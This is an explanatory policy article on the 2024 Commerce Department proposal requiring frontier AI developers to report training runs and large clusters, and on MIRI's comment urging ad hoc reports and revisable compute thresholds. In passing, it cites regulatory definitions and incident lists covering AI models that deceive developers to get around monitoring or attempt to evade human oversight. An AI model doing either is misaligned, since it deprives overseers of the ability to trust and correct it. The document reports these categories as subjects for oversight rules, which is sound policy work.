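# MIRI's comment on the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule for frontier AI models

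## The Commerce Department's proposed rule and MIRI's response

On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency best known for running export controls, proposed that companies building the largest AI models report to it every quarter. The requirement would also have applied to anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster, a set of networked machines that can work together to train or run such models. BIS published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal, and gave the public 30 days to respond. On the last day, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, filed an 11-page comment that supported the proposed rule and asked BIS to go further. The rule never took effect, but the proposal remains a detailed design for keeping a government informed about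 frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, and MIRI's comment records where one safety organization thought that design fell short.

### Where the rule came from

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial ...", on October 30, 2023. In section 4.2, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report their training activities, who held the model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws). Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

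The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The Federal Register notice gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards for end users.

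An executive order does not by itself create new powers over private companies, so the administration needed a statute. It chose the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry able to supply the national defense. Section 705 lets the President demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to administer the Act, and it expressly covers studies of the capabilities of the country's industrial base. Executive Order 13603 had already delegated this power to Commerce in 2012, and BIS had long used it to survey industrial sectors about their employment, supply chains and research.

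The AI work began as another of these surveys. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent mandatory questions to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. The proposed rule would have made this one-time survey a standing requirement by adding section 702.7 to the survey regulations. Companies that had already answered in full would have reported only what had changed.

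### How reporting would have worked

The duty applied to any "covered U.S. person", a far wider category than the few companies BIS had in mind. It takes in citizens and permanent residents, anyone physically in the United States, and every organization formed under US law, including its foreign branches. Universities and research centers count. What narrows the field is a pair of reporting thresholds. A covered person would have had to notify BIS on doing either of these things, or on planning to do so within six months:

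- conducting a training run that uses more than 10^26 computational operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster whose machines communicate over data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, and whose theoretical peak for AI training exceeds 10^20 operations per second.

The first figure measures training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, and the second measures a cluster's speed. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its full theoretical speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of peak performance, so the same job would take three to five weeks. The owner of a cluster that only just required a report could therefore train a model that also required one within a single quarter.

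BIS said the training threshold was meant to catch dual-use foundation models, but the regulatory text covers "any AI model training run" above the threshold, whatever the model can do. It defines training to include later fine-tuning as well as the initial pre-training. A company would not have had to decide whether its model was dangerous to know whether it had to report. BIS left models trained mainly on biological sequence data to a separate survey. Biden's order had set a much lower threshold for those models, 10^23 operations.

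Once a company crossed a threshold, or planned to, it entered a fixed timetable.

| Step | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly notification | The company emails BIS, identifying activities above a threshold that it plans for the next six months | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Questions | BIS sends detailed questions and the company answers all of them | 30 calendar days after receipt |
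| Corrections | BIS flags an incomplete notification or answer and the company resubmits, more than once if need be | 14 calendar days after each notice |
| Clarifications | BIS asks follow-up questions about the answers | 7 calendar days, unless the company requests an extension |
| Nothing to report | A company with no current activity above a threshold affirms that fact | Each quarterly date, for seven quarters after its last notification of activity |

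Suppose that in April a company plans a qualifying run for September. Under the proposed rule, it would have to report the run in its April 15 notification, which covers plans through October 15, and again in its July notification. The notifications themselves would contain little information. Most of the detail would come from the company's answers to BIS's questions, which would have to cover training activities and their security, the ownership and protection of model weights, red-team results, and other information bearing on safety or national security. BIS could also add topics. If it sent its questions on the day the April notification arrived, it would have the answers by May 15, but the proposed rule set no deadline for BIS to send the questions.

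The preamble and the regulatory text do not quite match on what a notification covers. In the preamble, BIS described quarterly reports on both activities during the quarter and plans for the next six months, but the regulatory text on timing specifies only the plans. If notifications cover only plans, a training run that a company decided on and finished between two filing dates might never be reported.

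BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time of publication, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold. The estimated range of companies is surprisingly wide given that BIS had surveyed the likely developers that January, though it may have kept the range vague to protect their answers. BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

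BIS invited comments on the whole proposal but asked about three matters in particular. It asked whether quarterly reporting was right or another arrangement would provide timely information. It asked how to collect and store the information, which it called "extremely sensitive" and which the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing unless the President finds that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. It also asked about the thresholds, which Commerce was under orders to update as the technology changed.

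### MIRI's comment

MIRI was founded in 2000 and focuses mainly on AI systems that might surpass human intelligence. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart signed the comment for its Technical Governance Team, which works on the technical side of AI policy.

MIRI (2024) gave two main reasons for supporting strong reporting requirements. It wanted the government and society to be ready for rapid advances in the coming years, and called the future of the technology its "main concern". It also wanted a clear picture of the present, including the risks of current systems and what developers were doing to reduce them. MIRI also wrote that the information might be crucial for national security, defense production, and "being able to prevent or halt dangerous AI development". The short summary on the team's website, MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), gives only the two main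 reasons and leaves out preventing or halting dangerous development.

It is also absent from BIS's case for the rule, which concerns the supply of AI models. BIS reasoned that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI models, that dual-use foundation models could improve those products, and that other countries were working toward the same end. It concluded that the government needed to know how many American companies were building such models to decide whether to "stimulate development" or support particular types.

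BIS justified its questions about safety in much the same way. It argued that an unreliable model could cause accidents in military use, where the margin for error is small, and that a hostile actor could disable or manipulate a badly secured one. BIS turned to the danger of others using these models only at the end of its argument. It asked for red-team results on biological weapons, software exploits, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication, so that the defense industrial base could prepare for adversaries who used AI in these ways.

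MIRI and BIS wanted many of the same facts for purposes that could conflict. If a company reported that it was about to train a model far beyond its predecessors, BIS might look for ways to help the project, while MIRI might want it stopped. Part of the difference is probably legal, since the Defense Production Act supports demands for information in the service of defense supply, and a rule written openly to restrain AI developers would have had a weaker legal basis. The two positions also overlap more than their stated aims suggest, because BIS's definition of the models it meant to track includes evasion of human control, one of MIRI's central worries.

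MIRI asked that developers and cluster operators describe their own procedures for shutting systems down. Their answers would show whether a halt was practical. The proposed rule would not have given BIS the power to stop a training run, and MIRI did not request that power for BIS. Another law would have to settle who could order a halt and on what grounds.

The comment responds in order to the three issues BIS raised. MIRI found the quarterly schedule "generally appropriate" but also wanted ad hoc reports of unexpected developments. It proposed tiers of confidentiality for storage and urged BIS to revise the thresholds regularly. These replies fill less than half of the document. The rest, starting on the sixth page, consists of questions BIS could ask companies about computing clusters and AI development, and a proposal to name clusters as a fifth topic in the rule.

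### What became of the rule

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as one of 78 items rescinded in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance", or to propose doing so.

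The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but not the legal authority BIS had relied on. BIS traced that authority to the Defense Production Act through Executive Order 13603, and Trump's January orders changed neither.

The proposal's formal status is less clear. BIS appears to have published no final rule, notice of withdrawal or reply to the comments. Agencies mark both finished and withdrawn rules as "completed" in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of regulations in progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*. A separate federal list, the *Regulatory Reform Report* for fiscal year 2025, has nine completed actions for Commerce. The AI reporting rule is not among them, and the only BIS entry concerns firearms licenses. This is weak evidence of the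 proposal's status, because the list tracks actions under Trump's deregulation order and could easily omit a proposal that had never been in force. The safest description of the rule is "proposed but never finalized".

Federal policy now relies on cooperation. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Those partners might be companies that run critical infrastructure, so the government's early access can end well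 before a model's public release. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

The 2026 order gives the government information about a model much later than the proposed rule would have. Under the rule, every developer above a fixed amount of compute would have had to report to BIS, which would have learned of most large training runs before they began. Under the order, agencies examine a model's cyber capabilities shortly before other outsiders receive it, and only if its developer chooses to show it to them. Owners of computing clusters have nothing to report. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to identify the risks.

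The word "voluntary" may still understate the pressure on companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, described the arrangement as licensing in all but name. Conner also noted that by mid-October the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

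On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed another set of voluntary commitments, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, identify as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the President's preferred name for AI in general. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, found no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

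## How often developers should report

MIRI accepted BIS's quarterly schedule, including the requirement to report plans for the next six months, but proposed two changes. Developers would also report when something unexpected happened between the quarterly dates, and BIS would adjust the regular reporting interval as the pace of AI development changed.

MIRI also set an outer limit, writing that "any reduction in the reporting frequency below six months" would make the schedule insufficient. The wording is ambiguous because six months is a length of time, not a frequency. It more likely means that companies must report at least twice a year, though a reader could take it to mean that they must always look at least six months ahead. The first reading fits the design of the rule, in which each notification covers plans for the following six months. Quarterly filings therefore cover every date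 twice, and half-yearly filings would cover every date once. At any longer interval, some dates would fall outside every notification.

MIRI also raised the problem that developers cannot know everything they will be doing six months from now, which no reporting schedule can solve. Large training runs often take months, but better algorithms and post-training enhancements, such as fine-tuning a finished model or giving it tools, can raise a model's abilities, and perhaps its risks, much sooner.

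### Ad hoc reports

Under MIRI's amendment, a developer would report significant, unanticipated developments and any departure from its filed plans without waiting for the next quarterly date. MIRI suggested a deadline of one business week. The comment gives one example, a company that unexpectedly decides to train a model above the reporting threshold. MIRI also worried that a purely quarterly schedule could encourage developers to start risky training runs just after filing.

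If a company files its notification on October 15 and decides the next day to train a model above the threshold, its next notification would be due on January 15 under the proposed rule, 91 days after the decision. MIRI's amendment would require the company to notify BIS by about October 23.

The whole training run could fit inside those 91 days. A cluster at the reporting threshold needs 11.6 days at its theoretical peak to perform 10^26 operations, or 29 days if it averages 40% of that speed. At the slower speed, a run that began on the day of the decision would end on November 14, two months before the January notification. If notifications cover only plans, the developer might never report the run.

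This gap concerns only unplanned runs. If the company had already planned the run on October 15, it would have had to report it that day, along with any other qualifying run planned through mid-April. Truly unplanned runs of this size are probably rare, because a developer has to reserve machines and prepare data before starting. The more realistic problem is that BIS did not define "plans" in the Federal Register notice. A company could have everything ready, delay its formal decision until the day after a filing, and call the run unplanned. Ad hoc reports would remove most of the benefit of waiting, because the reporting deadline would run from the decision itself.

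Even so, BIS might not learn much before the run ended if the company reported it within a week, because the company would still have 30 days to answer BIS's questions. If it reported the run on October 23 and BIS sent questions the same day, the answers would be due on November 22, eight days after the run ended. A cluster with ten times the threshold capacity would finish the same run in about three days, before the one-week reporting deadline. MIRI proposed neither a shorter deadline for answers in such cases nor the simplest fix, which is to require notice before an unplanned run begins.

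The trigger also needs a more precise definition. MIRI did not say whether a two-week delay counts as a departure from stated plans, or how much larger than planned a run must be before the developer has to report the change. Post-training enhancements, MIRI's main example of fast progress, are even harder to cover because they may add very little compute. BIS would have to define the reportable ones by the new capabilities they give the model.

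The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, offered such a definition in its own comment, dated the same day as MIRI's. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) asked BIS to require companies to report "unforeseen system behaviors" within one week of discovery and again in their next quarterly report. Chaudhry defined these as dual-use capabilities that nobody would reasonably have expected from the activities a company had said it planned. Much as MIRI did, Chaudhry argued that capabilities advance unevenly and unpredictably, and that something important to national defense could emerge within days.

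BIS could have adopted both deadlines, which are almost the same length but start at different moments. The deadline in MIRI's example starts with a decision, before the new model exists, while Chaudhry's starts when a developer discovers what a system can do. If the company in the October example trained its model and found only the abilities it expected, Chaudhry's rule would not require a report. If another developer gave an old model new tools and found that it could carry out serious cyberattacks, Chaudhry's rule would clearly apply, but MIRI's would apply only if BIS read "significant, unanticipated developments" broadly.

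Chaudhry also proposed that a company's first notification summarize all its qualifying activities to date, and that later ones describe changes in its safety and security measures for past, current and planned activities. This would have made it harder for the government to lose track of completed training runs.

### Tying the interval to training runs

MIRI's second amendment recommended a regular reporting interval "proportional to the current typical length of large AI training runs", which BIS would revise as conditions changed. To guide these revisions, BIS might track how long large runs take and how accurately developers predict what they will do in the next six months.

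MIRI approved of quarterly reports and observed that large training runs often take months. It didn't specify how many reports companies should file per run, but these remarks suggest about one. On that basis, if typical runs shrank to six weeks, companies would file eight or nine times a year.

But a reporting interval proportional to the length of training runs can also grow. The compute in a training run is the cluster's speed multiplied by the time it runs, so developers can train a bigger model by training for longer. If typical runs stretched from three months to nine, a strictly proportional schedule would have companies reporting every nine months, past MIRI's own limit, even as the runs got larger. BIS could avoid this by shortening the interval when runs get shorter but capping it at a quarter.

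Near-continuous training is a harder case because the rule also counts later fine-tuning as training. A developer might train a model for three months and then add a round of reinforcement learning every few weeks for two years. Its typical run lasts a few weeks if each round counts separately, but more than two years if everything counts as one run. A reporting interval proportional to run length would be much longer under the second count, even though the developer did the same work.

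MIRI acknowledged that the length of training runs might stop being the main metric because of two developments. The first was the use of more inference compute, which can often improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer on each problem, without another training run. The second was AI that could do AI research. MIRI predicted that the government would probably need more frequent reports as these developments emerged.

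OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, provides some evidence on the prediction about AI research. It measured how much coding agents were speeding up the company's own work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Estimated success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

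These figures support the first half of MIRI's prediction. AI is taking on real research, and its success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. In that time, a company reporting under the proposed rule would have had three quarterly reporting dates, while one reporting annually might have had none.

The second half of the argument, that reports must therefore come more often, does not yet follow. Agents that finish half of the shorter tasks do not double the speed of research, because people still have to do the rest, and the tasks agents handle badly can hold up the ones they handle well. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's figures undercut forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Naam finds that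 the tasks benchmark trends would imply agents can complete with 80% success are 33 times longer than the ones they complete at that rate in OpenAI's internal work.

The evaluation organization METR sees fast progress in its own tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The two findings can both be true, since agents may improve quickly on benchmarks and still struggle with messier work inside a company. But BIS could not easily set its reporting interval by the speed of AI progress when experts differ so widely on how to measure it.

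The more useful half of MIRI's suggestion is to base the reporting schedule on how accurate developers' plans turn out to be. BIS could compare what each company said it would do with what it then did. If companies regularly trained models they had not listed six months earlier, the schedule would be too slow, whatever the reason. BIS could make this comparison without a theory of how AI research is accelerating or an agreed definition of a training run's length, but it would need past notifications, which it never began to collect.

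### The case for annual reports

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS had not justified a quarterly schedule and should ask for reports once a year. It objected to the amount of work involved. The Chamber took BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year to mean at most 333 hours for each company. After surveying its members, it told BIS that this was too low, but it offered no figure of its own. It said companies would have to coordinate their infrastructure, modeling, red-teaming and legal teams, as well as the staff who forecast customers' demand for computing.

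The U.S. Chamber of Commerce weakened its own case by misreading the average of 333 hours per company as a maximum. That average assumes 15 companies share 5,000 hours. If five companies shared the same total, each would average 1,000 hours, or about half of one employee's working year. That is still a modest burden for a company able to train a model at this scale, although some of the hours would come from technical experts whose time is scarce.

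MIRI could reply that the Chamber's complaint is mostly about the questions. Nearly all the work the Chamber describes would go into answering them, not into the quarterly email. BIS could keep the quarterly email, send its full list of questions once a year, and in between ask only about new runs and important changes.

Making the email itself annual would save little work and leave about six months of each year uncovered. A notification each October would cover plans only until mid-April. If a company decided in November to train a model the following May, it could finish the run before its next report. BIS could ask for a full year of plans instead, but MIRI already doubted that developers could predict their plans six months ahead.

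The burden is a fair objection to some of MIRI's own proposals, however. MIRI proposed several pages of additional questions and did not say whether an ad hoc report should lead to another round of questions from BIS. A company whose plans changed often might have to answer two or three long questionnaires in a quarter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was also right to ask for clarity on routine matters, such as whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it has already reported.

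### Timetables in other laws and proposals

The closest match to MIRI's ad hoc report is Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, which was adopted in June 2024 and was already law when MIRI wrote. It requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the Act's test for "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will, rather than on a fixed filing date. The Act presumes that a model meets the test once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of BIS's figure. Under the Act, the company in the October example would know on October 16 that its model was going to qualify and would have until October 30 to report it, about halfway through the 29-day run.

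California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets both a regular reporting schedule and deadlines for reporting incidents. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* quotes the statute as also allowing "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer", so companies can propose a slower one. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. These incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, according to a California State Assembly analysis. California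 would not learn from any of these required reports that a large training run was about to start.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on June 25, 2026 that would tie reporting entirely to events. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about any listed incident or capability. The list includes attempts by a model to evade human oversight, theft of model weights, serious cyber or weapons capabilities, and near misses that ended well only by luck. It also includes evidence that a model, unprompted, can materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes the implications for national security or public safety could be serious. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records the bill as H.R. 9477, referred to the House Energy and Commerce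 Committee.

The seven-day deadline is closer to Chaudhry's request than to MIRI's example, because it runs from when a developer learns of a problem. Moran's bill also sensibly limits the burden of urgent reports. A developer need include only what it knows in its first report, and it sends supplements as it learns more. BIS could have handled ad hoc reports the same way.

A month later Representative Jay Obernolte drafted a broader bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with tighter timing than California's. Developers would still summarize the risks of internal use every three months, but they could adopt another schedule only if a Commerce Department official agreed. They would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an earlier House draft had allowed 15 days.

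Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a timetable with the same two parts as MIRI's. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's 2026 blueprint for federal law, would require developers to file confidential disclosures every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and to report any material change within four business days. The quarterly filings would be based on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of compute devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person reviews. Regulators could change the filing deadlines without new legislation, which would give them the flexibility MIRI wanted for BIS.

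The similarity is not evidence of influence. ARI does not mention MIRI, and it says it based its proposal on the Securities and Exchange Commission's system for public companies, which file a quarterly report called a 10-Q and an 8-K when something important happens in between. The blueprint's main text counts the four days from the discovery of a material change, but one of its tables counts them from the change itself. Automation tends to increase gradually over weeks, so the two dates could be far apart.

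| Law or proposal | Regular report | Report prompted by an event | Notice of a planned training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's proposed rule (2024) | Every quarter | None | Yes, if planned by the filing date |
| MIRI's comment (2024) | Every quarter, adjusted over time | One business week | Yes, including unplanned runs |
| EU AI Act (2024) | None for planned runs | Two weeks after the model meets the test, or the developer learns it will | Yes, once the developer knows the model will qualify |
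| California's SB 53 (2025) | Every three months, or a schedule the developer specifies | 15 days; 24 hours if death is an imminent danger | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (June 2026 bill) | None | Seven days | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| ARI's blueprint (2026) | Every quarter, on automated AI research | Four business days | No |

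The American designs since 2024 have mostly set shorter deadlines, but the deadlines all run from later triggers: a risk assessment, an incident, a capability or a change in how a company does research. Under all of these designs, a developer could decide on October 16 to train the largest model in history and owe the government no notice until one of those triggers occurred.

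## Which training runs should trigger a report

BIS's proposed rule would have required developers to report a planned training run only if it would use more than 10^26 operations. MIRI argued that any fixed number would go out of date, most likely by becoming too high, and asked BIS to revise its thresholds regularly. It did not object to 10^26 or propose a different number.

### MIRI's case for revising the threshold

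MIRI's argument assumes, without saying so, that the threshold exists to catch models with worrying capabilities. Training compute is only a proxy for those capabilities, and the relationship between them keeps changing. Developers find ways to reach the same performance with less training compute, and MIRI said the amount needed was halving about every 8 months. Developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, prompting it better, giving it tools, or letting it use more inference compute, as OpenAI had just done with o1. Models trained just below the threshold therefore become more capable every year, and a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was supposed to catch.

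MIRI called pre-training compute, the amount of computation used in the long first stage of training, "the best measure currently available", and recommended that BIS keep using it until a better one came along. BIS would use the companies' reports to decide when to change the threshold.

A weakness of that last step is that BIS would learn least about models just below the threshold, because only developers above it file reports. Those are the models that might justify lowering the threshold. BIS could also ask the reporting companies about their smaller models, but companies that trained only smaller models would still not report.

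MIRI also considered only lowering the thresholds. Its list of reasons to adjust them has an item 1, "Decrease in thresholds", but no item 2. It did not discuss the separate threshold for computing clusters, although the same reasoning applies there.

### How fast the required compute falls

MIRI took its 8-month figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They gathered test results for more than 400 language models, about 231 of which came with enough information to use, covering 2012 to 2023. Each result gives the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Their starting point was an established scaling law:

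L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other terms are constants. The researchers then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year, as if better methods had made the model and its dataset larger. The yearly increase that best fits the results is the rate of algorithmic progress. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the rates for parameters and data combine into a single rate for compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

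At one halving every 8 months, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about 9.5 (2^3.25) in the 26 months from October 2024 to December 2026. A developer could now match a 10^26-operation run from the time of the comment with about 1.05 × 10^25 operations. To keep covering the same level of capability, BIS would have had to cut its threshold almost to the European Union's.

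The uncertainty is large, however. In the version Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2024, the estimate is still about 8 months, but the 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months. They are themselves skeptical of the fastest rates.

Patel and Han (2026) made a more recent estimate from direct experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a gain of about 44-fold in six years, which means the compute needed for the same performance halved about every 13 months.

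| Halving time | Basis | Fall in required compute over 26 months | Compute that now matches 10^26 operations in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Ho and colleagues, conference version, fast end | 8,192-fold | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 5 months | Ho and colleagues, first version, fast end | 37-fold | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | Central estimate in both versions | 9.5-fold | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| 13 months | Patel and Han | 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 |
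| 14 months | Ho and colleagues, first version, slow end | 3.6-fold | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 22 months | Ho and colleagues, conference version, slow end | 2.3-fold | 4.4 × 10^25 |

Every row supports MIRI's view that the threshold should fall if its purpose is to track capability. The rows differ on how much BIS should have lowered it by now, from a factor of two to a factor of ten or more. The 2-month row is hard to believe, since it would put the capability of a frontier model within reach of a very small budget.

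All these figures also extend trends measured on older or smaller models to the largest ones. Ho and colleagues warned that some improvements work only at certain scales, and they found no compelling evidence that modern methods let extremely small models match much larger ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives stronger reasons for caution. In its experiments, efficiency improved only about 7.9-fold at the performance level of a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) trained with 10^15 operations. At 2023 levels of compute, switching to transformers from an older design accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data.

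On that account, efficiency improves in occasional large jumps, with long periods of small refinements between them. A rule that halved the threshold every 8 months would then be too strict in most years and far too lax just after a jump. MIRI's vaguer request for regular revision is therefore easier to defend than its 8-month figure. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which MIRI also cited, Heim and Koessler suggested reviewing the number at least every couple of months. But BIS wrote the number into the text of the regulation, so each change would probably have needed another round of rulemaking, which would have been too slow to keep up with a review every two months.

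The same arithmetic applies to clusters. At a realistic speed, a cluster at BIS's threshold takes about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. If 1.05 × 10^25 operations now achieve the same result, a cluster one-tenth as fast, which its owner need not report, can perform them in about 30 days.

### The jump in 2026

New data from OpenAI suggest that pre-training has recently sped up. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

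This does not mean that the compute needed for a given capability now halves seven times as often, because loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when methods improve. The difference matters to BIS because a fixed threshold covers larger runs without revision but does not account for better methods.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. If so, part of the drop is a one-time catch-up, and BIS should not assume the new rate will continue. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have shown it. Separating these causes would require knowing how much compute each model used, which is the kind of information the proposed rule could have given BIS.

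The years before the jump may matter more for MIRI's argument. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An agency watching only pre-training would have seen little of that progress.

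### Capability added after pre-training

For this part of the argument, MIRI drew on *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which measures each post-training enhancement by its "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 70% on a test once it has a new tool, and a model without the tool would need compute C′ to reach 70%. The gain is C′ divided by C. Most of the enhancements in the paper had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

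These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often could calculate only a lower bound from other papers' results. The gains also apply only to particular tests. For example, teaching a model to use a calculator may improve its arithmetic as much as using 20 times more compute would, without improving its translation. This limitation matters less here than it would elsewhere, because a narrow gain in cyberattacks or biology could be enough to make a model dangerous.

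BIS's proposed rule would count fine-tuning as training, which the Federal Register notice defines as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. But the duty to report would depend on the size of the training run.

A company might download a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it to find software vulnerabilities, using 2 × 10^24 operations, one-fiftieth of the threshold. On the most natural reading, the fine-tuning is a separate training run, so the company would report nothing. If the original developer had done the same work, BIS would probably have learned of it, because that developer would already be answering questions about its training activities.

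BIS could instead add the fine-tuning compute to the compute already used to train the model. Then everyone who fine-tuned this model, even briefly, would have to report. Heim and Koessler opposed counting fine-tuning for this reason, among others. Developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, and in 2024 fine-tuning usually used around 1% as much compute as pre-training. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, suggests adding up all the computation that goes into improving a model before its release.

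Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem either. BIS would have to set it below 2 × 10^24 to catch this one fine-tune, and would then receive reports on every ordinary training run of that size. A better rule would require a report whenever a model above the threshold is fine-tuned for a listed purpose, such as cyberattacks or biology, however little compute the fine-tuning uses.

Inference compute is even harder to account for. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, then have it write 100 solutions to each problem and use a second model to pick the best. Davidson and colleagues found that on one mathematics benchmark, this technique improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26 times, while using about 200 times as much compute per answer. On that benchmark, the model would perform like one trained with over 10^27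 operations. The extra computation doesn't change the model, so it doesn't count as training and the developer has no run to report.

This developer might still have to report under the cluster threshold. Answering many difficult questions at 200 times the normal cost takes a lot of hardware, and BIS wanted reports on large clusters whatever their owners used them for. But a developer who rents its computing power, or needs only a few very good answers, could avoid that threshold too.

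Real reasoning models fall between these two cases, because developers train them to use inference compute well. They do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and is rewarded for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which were improving two to three times as fast as other models.

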